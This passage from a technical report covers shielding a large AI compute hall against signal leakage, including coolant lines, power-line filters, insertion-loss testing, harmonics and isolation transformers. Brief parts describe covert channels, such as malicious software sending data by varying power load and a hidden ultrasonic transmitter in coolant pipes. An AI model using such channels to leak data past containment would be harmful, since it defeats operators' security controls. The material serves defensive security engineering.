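The assumed bandwidth of 100 kHz is a more serious problem because, with a resistance of 20 million ohms, it implies a stray capacitance of only about 0.08 picofarads. A 2-meter column of water running 10 cm from grounded metal would have about 30 picofarads of stray capacitance. The same method would then give a bandwidth of about 270 Hz and a data rate of about 5 kilobits per second. A transmitter could use frequencies above that limit, but the signal would weaken.

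A wide plastic pipe would carry more data because its resistance is much lower. For a pipe 150 mm across and 2 meters long, with a stray capacitance of 70 picofarads, the same method gives about 400 kilobits per second. MIRI's headline figure is plausible for a pipe this wide, but it seems too high for the narrow column.

Bare metal pipe largely blocks this route because the wall touches the water all the way around and short-circuits the signal. In an ideal metal pipe, a voltage in the water falls by about 42 dB for every pipe diameter it travels. A paint or epoxy lining would weaken this protection by separating the water from the metal.

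### Grounding the coolant or letting it fall through air

MIRI proposes grounding both the metal pipe and the water inside it to the enclosure, ideally at separate places. In a shielded hall, the weld already grounds the pipe, and a sufficient length of bare metal grounds the water. These connections don't create a ground loop if the dielectric break is outside them.

Dielectric breaks and grounding do not stop sound. A break interrupts the metal but not the water, which carries sound as a pressure wave regardless of its electrical conductivity. The change from steel to plastic reflects some of the sound, but the rest continues into the pipe beyond. A heat exchanger's metal plates may not stop it either, since MIRI cites an experiment that sent 17 megabits per second through 63.5 mm of steel by ultrasound. MIRI also cites a rate of 4 megabits per second through layers of steel and water,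 but that signal crossed the layers rather than traveling along a pipe, so it is weak evidence about a long coolant main.

MIRI suggests blocking sound by letting the coolant fall through air into a tank inside the enclosure. Only about 0.1 percent of the sound energy in water passes into air, a loss of about 30 dB, and the sound loses about the same again when it re-enters water. The air gap would also prevent anyone from running a hidden cable through the coolant line. The tank could be transparent plastic, and grounding the water in it would block electrical signals too.

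The water has to break into drops as it falls, because an unbroken stream would still carry sound and current. The supply and the return both need a gap, since signals can travel against the flow.

For the 100 MW hall, about 2,390 liters of water would have to fall through each gap every second. With a half-meter drop and pumps that are 70 percent efficient, lifting the water back up would take about 17 kW per gap. The open tanks would probably be a bigger problem than the pumping power. Water exposed to air evaporates, collects dust and absorbs oxygen, which corrodes metal pipework. The pumps would also have to restore the pressure after each tank.

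A plastic tank would also expose the water to the electromagnetic fields in the hall, so the water would still have to leave through narrow metal tubes. In a hall with closed metal piping, the tanks are worth considering mainly if the operator expects someone to hide an ultrasonic transmitter in the equipment.

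## How power-line filters block signals and what they let through

A power-line filter uses frequency to separate a computer's supply current from the signals on the same wire. It lets through frequencies in its pass band, including the 50 or 60 Hz supply, and weakens those in its stop band, which usually starts at 10 or 14 kHz for a shielded hall. How well it works depends on how builders mount it, what they connect to it and how much current it carries.

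### Coils in series and capacitors to ground

The simplest filter has two parts. A coil sits in series with the conductor, so the whole supply current flows through it. A capacitor joins the conductor to the filter's metal case, which is part of the shield. Their impedances, in ohms, change with frequency in opposite directions:

Coil: X = 2πfL

Capacitor: X = 1 / (2πfC)

Here f is the frequency in hertz, L is the coil's inductance in henries and C is the capacitance in farads.

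A signal leaving the hall first reaches the coil, which opposes rapid changes in current. What gets past can continue along the supply cable or flow through the capacitor into the case. At high frequencies the capacitor is a much easier path than the cable, so most of the current returns to its source through the shield. At 60 Hz the coil has almost no effect and the capacitor conducts very little, so the supply current passes.

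Suppose one stage has a 100-microhenry coil and a 100-microfarad capacitor, on a conductor that carries 100 amperes at 277 volts (the voltage between phase and neutral in a 480-volt supply). If nothing else affects the circuit, the signal voltage beyond the filter is:

V(out) / V(in) = 1 / |1 − (f / f₀)²|

f₀ = 1 / (2π√(LC)) ≈ 1.6 kHz

| Frequency | Coil | Capacitor | Reduction in voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
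| 60 Hz | 0.038 ohms | 26.5 ohms | none |
| 14 kHz | 8.8 ohms | 0.11 ohms | 38 dB |
| 140 kHz | 88 ohms | 0.011 ohms | 78 dB |

Well above f₀, the attenuation of one stage rises by 40 dB for each tenfold increase in frequency. One stage could reach 100 dB at 14 kHz only if its f₀ were about 44 Hz, which is too close to the supply frequency, so designers put several stages in series. Three of the example stages provide about 113 dB at 14 kHz, and their combined attenuation rises by 120 dB per tenfold increase until stray coupling limits it.

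### Mounting the filter in the wall

NAVFAC keeps a filter's input and output terminals in separate metal compartments so that signals can't bypass the filter. In NAVFAC's TEMPEST specification, one end of each filter's case presses against the steel plate between the compartments, forming a radio-tight seal. The terminals project through an opening in the plate, so the only conductor from one compartment to the other runs through the filter.

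The plate has to be electrically continuous with the hall's wall. If an ordinary filter were mounted a meter inside the hall, the hall's fields could put a new signal on the bare conductor between the filter and the wall. Mounting it a meter outside would leave a meter of unfiltered wire in the open.

NAVFAC usually places the filter cabinet on the outer face of the shield and supports it separately so that its weight doesn't strain the metal. The compartment connected to the hall is then electrically inside the shield, so its cover needs a radio-frequency gasket and closely spaced screws. The screws on the supply compartment can be three or four times as far apart. If the cabinet has to go inside the hall, the supply compartment needs the gasket and closely spaced screws instead.

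An ordinary capacitor has two wire leads, and each acts as a small coil. With 20 nanohenries of lead inductance, a 1-microfarad capacitor resonates at about 1.1 MHz and becomes less effective as the frequency rises further. At 1 GHz, the leads alone have an impedance of about 126 ohms, so the capacitor diverts little of the signal to the case. A feedthrough capacitor avoids most of this inductance because the conductor runs through its middle and its outer electrode touches the barrier all the way around.

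Currie (2023), in *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*, rules out ordinary commercial filters for TEMPEST work for this reason. Manufacturers typically design them for use up to 30 MHz, and their two-lead capacitors resonate far below the gigahertz range. Currie is a director of MPE, which sells TEMPEST filters, but the lead calculation supports this conclusion.

### Why the neutral needs a filter too

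A differential-mode signal flows out on one conductor and back on another. A common-mode signal flows in the same direction on all the conductors and returns through the ground. Both kinds can travel on any conductor in the supply cable, so NAVFAC requires one filter for each phase and one for the neutral, or four filters for a three-phase supply with a neutral.

An unfiltered neutral would carry a signal out of the hall however good the filters on the phases were. Electricians connect the neutral to ground at the supply, which keeps it near zero volts at 60 Hz, but at higher frequencies the wire's inductance impedes the path to that ground. Ten meters of wire has an inductance of roughly 10 microhenries, which gives it an impedance of about 63 ohms at 1 MHz. The protective ground wire doesn't need a filter, because installers bond it directly to the shield.

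### What insertion loss measures

Insertion loss compares the voltage just beyond the filter's position before and after someone installs the filter:

Insertion loss = 20 × log₁₀(V without filter / V with filter)

The multiplier is 20, as it is for field strength, because the formula uses a ratio of voltages rather than powers. The military test standard *MIL-STD-220C* (2009) inverts the ratio, so a loss comes out negative, but catalogs generally list losses as positive numbers.

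The standard's test circuit has a 50-ohm source and a 50-ohm load, which suit radio instruments. Real power circuits have very different impedances. A supply may have a fraction of an ohm at low frequencies, and the impedance of a room full of computers varies with frequency and load. The table shows how much the performance of the example's single stage changes when an assumed 0.1-ohm source and 3-ohm load replace the test values.

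| Frequency | 50-ohm test circuit | 0.1-ohm source, 3-ohm load |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 kHz | 28 dB loss | 7.5 dB gain |
| 14 kHz | 47 dB loss | 37 dB loss |
| 100 kHz | 68 dB loss | 72 dB loss |

At 1.6 kHz, the impedances of the coil and capacitor cancel, and the stage resonates. The test circuit's resistance damps this resonance, so the test doesn't show it. In the low-impedance circuit, the same coil and capacitor more than double the signal voltage.

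The Department of Defense wrote the test to check quality during mass production, and acknowledges in the foreword that results have "little correlation" with performance in a particular application. Manufacturers can't easily correct for this. Longoria, who manages filter products at ETS-Lindgren, explains in *Some Problems Regarding PCI Testing Per MIL-STD-188-125* (2018) that they don't know what source or load impedances their filters will be connected to.

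A department store bought a filter to protect its theft-detection system from electrical noise and expected a reduction of 60 dB, but the noise rose by 10 dB. In a 2009 overview for IEEE, Kermit Phipps and Philip Keebler report that the filter behaved as expected in the 50-ohm laboratory test but amplified the signal by 8 dB when they lowered the source impedance. This is good evidence that impedance alone can stop a filter from working, though a commercial filter in a shop may be a poor guide to how a well-made TEMPEST filter performs.

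Early field measurements by the US Navy found a smaller but still serious shortfall in installed power filters, which provided 20 to 30 dB less than the required 100 dB of attenuation from 14 kHz to several megahertz.

### Testing at full current

A power filter's coil usually has a magnetic core that greatly increases its inductance. A strong enough current saturates the core, magnetizing it almost completely, and the inductance then falls sharply. If each coil in the three-stage example lost four-fifths of its inductance, the attenuation at 14 kHz would fall from about 113 dB to about 68 dB.

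Whether a filter coil saturates depends more on the peak current than on the average. A smooth alternating current of 100 amperes peaks at 141 amperes, and equipment that draws power in short pulses reaches higher peaks for the same average heating. A coil could therefore saturate and recover 120 times a second, letting signals out in bursts.

The usual tests can miss this because neither measures the filter at 14 kHz under load. The standard's unpowered test puts no load current through the coil, and its loaded test traditionally covers only 100 kHz to 20 MHz.

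In *A proposed set of new test methods may provide more accurate attenuation*, Phipps, Keebler and Connatser measured a generic 50-ampere filter specified to attenuate signals by 100 dB at 14 kHz. Its attenuation matched the specification in the unpowered 50-ohm test. But when the filter carried 30 amperes, it provided no attenuation at 14 kHz and amplified signals by about 25 dB just above 4 kHz.

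The comparison changed the impedances and the test method as well as the current, so it doesn't isolate the effect of saturation. The filter's cutoff rose from 6 to about 14 kHz. If saturation were the only cause, the coils would have lost about 80 percent of their inductance at 60 percent of their rated current, which would be a very poor design. Mismatched impedance probably contributed. Whatever the cause, a buyer who relied on the catalog would have had no protection at the bottom of the stop band.

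Buffer networks, one on each side of a filter, let testers measure the filter while it carries current. Without them, the low impedance of the power source would short-circuit the test signal. Each network contains a capacitor and a coil. The coil is in series with the power source or load, and it passes the supply current but blocks the test signal.

Lower test frequencies need larger coils. To present 500 ohms, ten times the impedance of the test instruments, a coil needs about 0.8 millihenries at 100 kHz but 5.7 millihenries at 14 kHz. It also has to carry the full load current without saturating. Extended buffer networks use these larger coils to take the loaded test down to 14 kHz.

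NAVFAC's pulse specification distinguishes two series of power filters by how they are tested under load. Manufacturers design "W" filters to meet their rating under load from 100 kHz to 20 MHz. They also test "X" filters under full load below 100 kHz, using extended networks. An "X" filter usually weighs two to three times as much, and larger cores would explain much of the difference. Two filters with the same nominal rating may differ greatly at 14 kHz, so a buyer should check the datasheet for the extended test.

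The pulse specification requires measurements at 20, 50 and 100 percent of full current. It also forbids loaded measurements "over the frequencies" in its shielding requirements, which could mean above those frequencies or throughout them. A contract should specify which meaning applies, because the second would rule out the most useful test. The TEMPEST specification clearly requires extended networks down to 14 kHz, including for loads above 100 amperes.

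Extended networks still use 50-ohm instruments, and Phipps and colleagues object that the networks' own coils and capacitors change the result. The IEEE 1560 standard also includes current injection, in which a clamp around the conductor induces the test signal. This method works from 100 Hz with more realistic sources and loads, but the 50-ohm test is still preferred at high frequencies.

Designers can also limit saturation directly. A table in the Corps of Engineers pamphlet *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and Tempest Protection for Facilities* allows a coil's inductance to change by only about 3 percent between no load and full load. *MIL-HDBK-419A* requires a filter to keep its specified attenuation at full load and at every frequency, because otherwise signals on the wires degrade the whole shield.

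In its installation guidance, NSA does not treat power filters as an assured way to suppress emanations. It prefers a custom filter for each piece of equipment to one large filter for the whole facility. A small filter carries less current, so its coils are easier to keep from saturating, and its designer knows what it will be connected to.

### The 2026 limits and their costs

The pulse specification gives most of the current design values. A project can change them, but they show how much disturbance to the power supply NAVFAC accepts to get attenuation.

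| Property | Value in the pulse specification | Component it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion loss | At least 100 dB from 14 kHz to 1 GHz | Sets the minimum size of coils and capacitors |
| Voltage drop | At most 2 percent at full resistive load | Coils |
| Reactive current | At most 30 percent of rated current | Capacitors |
| Load with substantial harmonics | Derate the filter by 50 percent | Heating and saturation |

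The TEMPEST specification has the same default of 100 dB of insertion loss but extends it to 10 GHz. The National Security Agency's specification for shielded enclosures is much harder to meet at low frequencies because it requires 100 dB starting at 1 kHz. To reach that with three stages, the example filter would need coils and capacitors about 11 times as large. The capacitors would then draw nearly 350 amperes to filter a 100-ampere supply. More stages would reduce this current but add resonances close to the supply frequency.

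**Voltage drop.** Larger coils block more of the signal, but they also oppose the supply current. In the example, a 100-ampere current at 60 Hz produces about 3.8 volts across each coil. With a resistive load, this voltage is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the supply, so it barely reduces the load voltage. The 2 percent test therefore mainly checks the winding's resistance.

Many computer power supplies draw current at harmonics, multiples of the supply frequency, and a coil's impedance rises with frequency. Just 20 amperes at the fifth harmonic, 300 Hz, would also produce 3.8 volts across the coil, which distorts the supply. Mansoor and Key (1998), in *Harmonic loading-related performance of power line filters for shielded enclosures*, add that such loads heat the filter and reduce its attenuation. A drop test with a resistor doesn't reveal these effects.

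**Reactive current.** Capacitors draw current from the supply and return it in each cycle, even when the computers are off. This current does no useful work, but it heats cables and uses some of their capacity. Each 100-microfarad capacitor in the example draws about 10.4 amperes, so three stages draw 31 percent of the rated current, just over the limit. With 61-microfarad capacitors, they would draw 19 percent and still provide about 100 dB at 14 kHz, but this would leave no margin for saturation.

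The current through the capacitors also flows into the metal case, which is one reason the shield needs a reliable ground connection. In a balanced three-phase supply, the currents from the three phases nearly cancel. In the original example, about 31 amperes would flow through the ground connection if one phase failed. The current may also set off ground-fault detectors when there is no fault, a problem NAVFAC warns about for fire alarm circuits.

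The TEMPEST specification limits "leakage current" to less than 1 milliampere but doesn't define the term. The limit may cover only current through imperfect insulation. If it covered all the current through the capacitors, the filter could have only about 0.01 microfarads at 277 volts, one ten-thousandth of one capacitor in the example, and could not provide 100 dB at 14 kHz with practical coils. A designer needs to ask NAVFAC or the manufacturer which current the limit covers.

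Capacitors stay charged after the power goes off. One example capacitor can hold nearly 8 joules, so NAVFAC requires resistors to drain the charge and a label telling technicians to ground the terminals before they start work.

**Harmonics.** Derating by 50 percent means that a 100-ampere filter may carry only 50 amperes. Grady (2012), in *Understanding Power System Harmonics*, puts the highest harmonic of usual interest at the 25th, or 1,500 Hz. These frequencies are within the filter's pass band, so their currents flow through its parts and heat them. A capacitor conducts more easily as frequency rises, so a fifth harmonic at 5 percent of the supply voltage drives a quarter as much current through it as the supply frequency does. Harmonics near a resonance can produce much larger currents.

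The 50 percent figure comes from a US Army laboratory. For *Effects of harmonics on EMI/RFI filters operating under nonlinear loading conditions* (1993), researchers bought filters, connected them to a known source of harmonics and recorded their temperatures. They then used a mathematical model to predict when the filters would fail. *The effects of nonlinear loads on EMI/RFI filters* (Briggs, Savignon and colleagues, 1994) reports that the filters dissipate little power when the supply current is a smooth 60 Hz wave.

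Halving the current cuts the heat in a winding to a quarter, so the rule leaves a generous margin. It may be too cautious for new equipment. *Understanding and Managing Power System Harmonics* (Holcomb and Briggs, 1994) lists computers among the main sources of harmonics, but many modern server power supplies shape their current to follow the supply voltage. An operator who wants to derate less should measure the harmonics of the actual servers at full and partial load.

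### What surge arresters add

Surge arresters divert a pulse to ground before it can damage equipment. Some use a metal-oxide material whose resistance drops sharply above a threshold voltage. Others use a spark gap, in which the air or other gas between two electrodes breaks down and conducts.

An electromagnetic pulse travelling along the supply cable first reaches the arrester in the filter's outer compartment. The filter's first coil, behind the arrester, resists the sudden current, which lets the voltage build up until the arrester fires. Most of the current then flows to ground, and the rest of the filter weakens what remains. NAVFAC requires the first coil to withstand at least 10,000 volts.

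The arrester's leads have to be short. A 300 mm lead has an inductance of roughly 0.3 microhenries, so a 4,000-ampere pulse that rises in 50 nanoseconds would produce about 24,000 volts across the lead alone. NAVFAC requires the total lead length to be less than 300 mm.

For arresters on a three-phase supply, NAVFAC recommends a threshold of 200 to 250 percent of the normal peak voltage. For a 277-volt conductor, that is about 780 to 980 volts, far too high for an emanation to trigger the arrester.

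Pulse and TEMPEST protection also have different standards of success. The pulse standard allows up to 10 amperes through a power filter during a test, which would be a very large current by TEMPEST standards. Longoria criticizes this limit for ignoring the filter's size, since 10 amperes is 10 percent of the rated current of a 100-ampere filter but less than 1 percent for a 1,200-ampere one.

ETS-Lindgren (2026) markets pulse-protected filters, rated from 10 to 1,200 amperes, for commercial and "non-TEMPEST" defense use. It advertises acceptance tests to the pulse standard, but Longoria notes that acceptance tests use resistive loads and no supply power. NAVFAC warns that, in limited testing, no existing combination of filter and arrester had survived the later, slower parts of the pulse. An operator who needs both pulse and TEMPEST protection should therefore ask for separate evidence of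 each.

### The signals that pass with the power

Even a perfect filter lets slow signals out of the hall. When the computers draw more power, the supply has to deliver more, and anyone measuring the current outside can see the change. A filter could hide the change only by supplying the difference from its own stored energy. The three-stage example stores at most about 26 joules, enough to run its 27.7-kilowatt load for about a millisecond.

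If a group of AI processors alternates between heavy calculation and waiting for data five times a second, the supply current rises and falls at the same rate, which creates signals at 55 and 65 Hz, on either side of the 60 Hz supply frequency. No practical filter of coils and capacitors could remove these signals without affecting the power supply. The pattern could reveal when a training run starts, stops or changes pace. Malicious software could also send data by varying the load.

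Protection is uncertain between the supply frequency and the stop band. The three example stages would provide about 55 dB at 5 kHz under ideal conditions, but the default requirement starts at 14 kHz. Near a resonance, the filter could make an outgoing signal stronger. Currie acknowledges that any unwanted signal inside the pass band gets through, and NSA makes the same point about filters on signal lines.

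NSA's guidance exempts some large sites from filtering AC power. The exemption applies if the facility's transformer has an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes and is within the inspectable space, the area where interception is impractical or where authorities can find and remove a listening device. NSA doesn't give a reason, but a likely one is that many unrelated machines on the same supply hide one another's signals.

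An AI hall draws many times more than 100 kilovolt-amperes, but its processors often work on the same training run and change their power use together, so their signals can add up instead of masking one another. An operator shouldn't rely on the 100 kilovolt-ampere rule without measuring the supply current while the hall runs its real workload.

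## Filters and isolation transformers for hundreds of megawatts

A hall that draws 300 MW at 480 volts needs about 1,800 power filters rated at 1,200 amperes each, or 2,400 if the neutral conductors also cross the shield. Bringing the power in at 34,500 volts would reduce the number to a few dozen, but no manufacturer appears to list a suitable filter for that voltage.

### Counting the filters

In a three-phase supply, the current in each phase is the power divided by √3 times the voltage between phases:

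I = 300,000,000 / (√3 × 480) ≈ 361,000 amperes

NAVFAC derates filters by 50 percent for harmonic loads, so a 1,200-ampere filter has 600 amperes of usable capacity. A set of three, one per phase, passes half a megawatt, enough for four 125 kW racks. A load of about 300 MW therefore needs about 600 filters on each phase.

Astrodyne TDI's product guide, *EMI Filter Solutions*, lists three- and four-line filters for data centers and secure rooms, rated for up to 2,500 amperes at 480 to 600 volts.

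| Voltage at the shield | Current per phase | Filter rating | Phase filters, derated by half | Phase filters at full rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 V | 361,000 A | 1,200 A | about 1,800 | about 900 |
| 480 V | 361,000 A | 2,500 A | about 870 | about 440 |
| 600 V | 289,000 A | 2,500 A | about 690 | about 350 |
| 34.5 kV | 5,020 A | none listed | unknown | unknown |

A high current rating doesn't guarantee good attenuation at low frequencies. Astrodyne TDI lists 100 dB from either 14 or 150 kHz up to 10 GHz, so buyers need to check which starting frequency applies to their model. ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Commercial and Defense Non-Tempest Powerline Filters* lists 80 dB from 10 MHz to 1 GHz and 100 dB from 1 to 20 GHz. It gives no figure below 10 MHz, where NAVFAC's TEMPEST specification also requires 100 dB.

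The independent tests of 1,200-ampere filters concern pulses, so they don't show how well the filters weaken a faint 14 kHz signal under load. CIE Online's *Ground-breaking MIL-STD single-line 1200A HEMP filters from MPE avoid overheating* reports that a US contractor, Jaxon, sent pulses of 50 to 2,500 amperes into MPE's filters and measured what came through. Miles (2023), in *MPE releases world first full Mil-Std-1A filter range*, reports later tests by the same contractor for a range of 16 to 1,200 amperes. MPE gave the filters in the first article only the insertion loss needed for pulse protection, which makes them less prone to overheating from harmonics but less suitable for a TEMPEST hall.

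NAVFAC warns that filters rated above 1,000 amperes may need independent testing because their ratings are nonstandard. A hardened power plant in Alaska used smaller filters from MPE, rated from 32 to 400 amperes, according to the trade magazine Power Systems Design.

Neither ETS-Lindgren nor Astrodyne TDI lists prices or delivery times with these products. Interference Technology, another trade publication, calls pulse filters "extremely expensive and bulky" but gives no figure. MPE had installed just over 5,000 lines of pulse filters worldwide when CIE Online published its article. This one hall would need almost half as many, all at the top of the range, which gives a rough idea of the supply problem.

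### Why a 34.5 kV filter is hard to build

At 34.5 kV, nine feeders of about 560 amperes could supply the whole hall. Each would have three conductors and no neutral, so the hall would need only 27 filters, one per conductor. The main obstacle is the voltage, which would be about 20,000 volts from each conductor to ground.

A filter's coils and capacitors have to suit the voltage and current of its load. For one of these feeders, each stage of the previous section's example filter would need a coil of about 1.3 millihenries and a capacitor of about 7.8 microfarads. Utilities routinely use high-voltage capacitors, but with long leads that keep live parts away from grounded metal. One meter of lead has an inductance of roughly 1 microhenry, which would resonate with this capacitor at about 57 kHz. Above that frequency, the capacitor would divert less of the signal as the frequency rose.

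A filter that works up to 10 GHz needs feedthrough capacitors. The insulation in these capacitors, between the live conductor and the grounded electrode around it, must be much thicker at 20,000 volts than at 277 volts and must also withstand lightning and switching surges. A manufacturer might build such a filter to order, but no rating, price or test result for one seems to be public.

Putting the transformers inside the shield only moves the 480-volt wiring inside with them, so this filter is still needed. The designer could build a separate shielded room for the transformers and put ordinary 480-volt filters between that room and the computers, but the hall would then need as many filters as before.

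### How the leaks add up

If 2,400 filters each weaken the same signal by 100 dB, the rule for adding leaks gives overall protection of 66 dB when the leaks have random phases and only 32 dB when their phases are aligned. The 32 dB figure is the better guide at 14 kHz, where signals from a common source would leave the hall almost in phase.

The result depends on whether the filters carry the same signal. If each set of filters feeds its own racks, a single server's emanation leaves mainly through one set, and the others add little to the leakage. The lower figures apply to signals that many servers produce together, such as the rhythm of a shared training run, or to a field that reaches all the power wiring in the hall.

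To keep 100 dB overall in those cases, each filter would have to provide between 134 and 168 dB. An ordinary factory test couldn't confirm that, because NAVFAC requires test instruments to measure only 10 dB beyond the specified loss, or 110 dB for a 100 dB filter. The designer would gain more by using fewer filters and giving each one its own group of racks.

### Sharing current between parallel filters

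A 480-volt transformer rated at 2.5 MVA delivers about 3,000 amperes per phase. Its output could pass through five derated filters in parallel on each phase, but the current divides equally only if the filters' impedances match. NAVFAC requires each filter's current to be within 5 percent of the average.

MPE warns that a 10 percent difference in resistance overloads the lowest-resistance filter by 10 percent and raises its heating by 21 percent. CIE Online adds that if that filter fails, the extra current could make the others fail in turn. MPE was promoting a filter with no parallel parts, but its arithmetic is about right for one mismatched filter among many. In a group of five, the mismatched filter carries about 9 percent more current than average, which still exceeds NAVFAC's limit.

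Cable lengths also matter. If a filter has a resistance of 0.5 milliohms, an extra 1.5 meters of copper cable with a cross-section of 500 square millimeters raises the total resistance by about 10 percent. The coils also need similar inductances, because at 60 Hz inductance can oppose the current more than resistance does.

Derating makes a chain of failures less likely. When one of five filters fails, the current in each of the others rises from 600 to 750 amperes, well within the 1,200-ampere rating. With three filters carrying about 1,000 amperes each, the loss of one would leave the other two 25 percent overloaded. NAVFAC requires filters to withstand a 40 percent overload for 15 minutes, so the operator would have a short time to reduce the load.

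Separate circuits avoid the sharing problem. Each set of filters would feed its own switchboard and half a megawatt of racks, with no connection to other circuits inside the hall. A failed filter would shut down four racks without sending their current through the neighboring filters, but spare capacity on one circuit couldn't be used by another.

A short circuit just beyond one of these filters is more severe because all the fault current passes through the filter. A 2.5 MVA transformer with a typical impedance of 6 percent can deliver about 50,000 amperes into a fault. NAVFAC requires a 1,200-ampere filter to withstand at least 42,000 amperes, so a filter that barely met this requirement would be too weak. ETS-Lindgren rates its 1,200-ampere model for 150,000 amperes.

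### Heat and failures

At half current, a filter that just meets NAVFAC's limit on voltage drop loses 1 percent of the supply voltage, so the hall's filters could turn up to 3 MW into heat. Good filters should produce much less heat. With a resistance of 0.5 milliohms each, 1,800 of them would produce about 320 kW, which would still require planned cooling.

Some of the heat comes from the steel around the conductors, where the changing magnetic field of a large alternating current drives eddy currents (circulating currents). The fields of the three phases would nearly cancel if all three conductors passed through one hole, but separate filters need separate holes. *Design Of High Current HEMP Filters For Reliability* (Turner and Rimmer, 2014) describes how MPE allowed for this effect in designing a 1,200-ampere filter. The temperature rise of the filter's case fell from 30 to 18 °C, and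 its calculated average time between failures rose from 256,000 to 406,000 hours.

Even the better figure, an average of 406,000 hours per failure, would mean about 52 failures a year among 2,400 filters, but it is probably too pessimistic. Turner and Rimmer also examined 42 filters after 20 years of service and reported no electrical failures, whereas that average would predict about 18. With no failures in 7.4 million filter-hours, the true rate is unlikely to be higher than one in about 2.5 million hours, or nine a year for this hall. That estimate assumes that 1,200-ampere filters are as reliable as the ones in the sample, whose ratings the paper doesn't give.

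### Reactive current and resonance

NAVFAC's 30 percent limit on reactive current applies to a filter's full rating, so derating doubles the reactive current in proportion to the useful load. In this hall, 600 filters per phase could draw 216,000 amperes of reactive current, or 60 percent of the current the computers use:

Q = √3 × 480 × 216,000 ≈ 180 megavolt-amperes

Reactive current is a quarter of a cycle out of step with useful current, so the supply would have to deliver √(300² + 180²), or about 350 megavolt-amperes (MVA). That would require 140 transformers of 2.5 MVA instead of 120. When the computers are idle, the reactive current could raise the supply voltage. Coils connected between the phases could cancel much of the reactive current, but they would take up space and add losses.

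The filters' capacitors can also resonate with the supply transformers. The resonant frequency, as a multiple of the supply frequency, is approximately:

h = √(S / Q)

The filters' capacitors resonate with the transformer's inductance at about √(S/Q) times the supply frequency, where S is the power the transformer could deliver into a short circuit and Q is the reactive power of the filters it feeds. For a 2.5 MVA transformer with 6 percent impedance, S is about 42 MVA. The filters for 2.5 MW of load would draw up to 1.5 megavars, which on a 60 Hz supply puts the resonance at about 5.3 times the supply frequency, or 316 Hz. This is close to the fifth harmonic at 300 Hz, so even a small harmonic current from the computers could produce a large voltage and overheat the capacitors.

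NAVFAC allows a filter to increase the distortion of the supply voltage by no more than 2.5 percent, but the factory test uses a resistive load and can't reproduce the resonance between the filters and the supply. The impedance of the wider grid lowers the resonant frequency, and switching filters on or off changes it. An engineer would need to model the whole supply with different numbers of circuits running.

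### Finding room for the cabinets

ETS-Lindgren's 1,200-ampere cabinet, which holds three or four filters, measures 257 by 135 by 61 cm. Placed side by side, 600 of them would form a row 810 meters long. The 100-by-50-meter example hall described earlier has 300 meters of wall, so the cabinets would have to stand nearly three deep or occupy several floors.

Their combined footprint is about 490 square meters. Adding a one-meter aisle in front of each brings the total to 1,300 square meters, about a quarter of that hall's floor area. A designer would probably put them in separate electrical rooms along the outside of the shield.

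### What an isolation transformer does

An isolation transformer transfers power magnetically between two windings that are not electrically connected. Normally, current flows out along one conductor and back along another, magnetizing the iron core, and the changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the second winding. A common-mode signal raises the voltage of all the conductors together, so it drives little current through the winding and barely magnetizes the core.

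An isolation transformer's windings are close enough to act as the plates of a capacitor, so a common-mode signal can cross between them. An electrostatic screen blocks most of this coupling. Hammond Power Solutions' *Typical Shielded Noise Attenuation* describes the screen as a thin sheet of grounded metal, generally copper foil, between the windings. The signal's current flows to the screen and returns through the ground connection. The foil has a gap so that it doesn't form a short-circuited turn around the core.

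The transformer passes a differential-mode signal near the supply frequency along with the power, because it transfers both between its windings in the same way. At higher frequencies it weakens the signal somewhat, because part of the magnetic field from one winding misses the other and acts like an inductor in series.

The common-mode attenuation figures in the table are typical values for a transformer with one screen, from Hammond Power Solutions' *What are the types of shielded isolation transformers?* The differential-mode figures are calculated for a transformer with 6 percent impedance, assuming that the signal source and the receiver each have the transformer's full-load impedance. The last column gives the attenuation of the ideal three-stage filter from the previous section.

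| Frequency | Transformer, common mode | Transformer, differential mode | Three-stage filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz | not listed | 0 dB | none |
| 1 kHz | 60 dB | 1 dB | may amplify |
| 5 kHz | 60 dB | 9 dB | about 55 dB |
| 14 kHz | 60 dB | 17 dB | about 113 dB |
| 1 MHz | 60 dB | uncertain | limited by mounting |

A second screen raises common-mode attenuation to between 60 and 80 dB. The manufacturer's page also gives 40 dB at 1 MHz for a transformer with one screen, which conflicts with its own 60 dB figure. These figures are for noise arriving from the supply. An emanation travels the other way and meets different impedances, so a buyer would need outgoing measurements on the actual transformer. No such measurements seem to be public for units of several hundred kilowatts.

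Gabrielson and Reimold warn in *Suppression of Power Line Noise with Isolation Transformers* that these transformers work only with proper shielding and grounding. In this hall, the transformer's screen should connect to the inside of the metal shield by a very short lead. A wire running from the screen through the wall to the building's ground would carry the signal the screen collects out of the hall.

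Using many transformers in parallel also weakens their protection, because their capacitances add. Suppose a screen reduces the capacitance between a transformer's windings from 5 nanofarads to 5 picofarads, a 60 dB improvement. Six hundred screened transformers in parallel would have a total capacitance of 3 nanofarads, more than half that of one unscreened transformer.

### Using transformers and filters together

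Isolation transformers and filters work best at different frequencies. In Technical Report 32-945, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) recommended filters for differential-mode noise above about 20 kHz. For common-mode noise, it found filters useful mainly above 10 MHz and offered screened isolation transformers as another remedy. This advice concerns noise that disturbs equipment, but the same electrical principles apply to outgoing signals. TEMPEST filters with large capacitors to the case should work on common-mode signals far below JPL's 10 MHz figure.

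NAVFAC recommends transformers for a different reason, to protect the filters from harmonics. Its pulse specification puts a shielded isolation transformer on the input side of each large harmonic load, such as a variable-speed motor drive or an uninterruptible power supply. For many small loads, such as computers, it allows either derating the filters or placing shielded isolation transformers between the filters and the loads.

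A transformer can keep some harmonics out of the filters. If its primary windings are connected in a triangle (a delta connection), equal third harmonics in the three phases circulate around the triangle instead of flowing back toward the supply. The fifth and seventh harmonics still get through, although the transformer's inductance may reduce them.

For the 300 MW hall, this choice could reduce the number of filters from 2,400 to about 900. If transformers make derating unnecessary, the hall could use 900 phase filters instead of 1,800. The neutral wouldn't need filters because it would start at the transformer's secondary winding, inside the shield. The filters' total reactive current would fall by half.

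The transformers would add equipment, and at 98.5 to 99 percent efficiency they would lose 3 to 4.5 MW as heat, which the hall's cooling system would have to remove. NAVFAC doesn't say how much harmonic current can remain before derating is necessary again, so the operator should measure the current through a filter before relying on the smaller number.

### Other ways to bring in the power

The alternatives differ in how many conductors cross the shield and how much of the computers' changing power use can still be observed from the grid.

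| Arrangement | Power conductors through the shield | Load changes visible from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 480 V with derated filters | about 2,400 | Nearly all slow changes |
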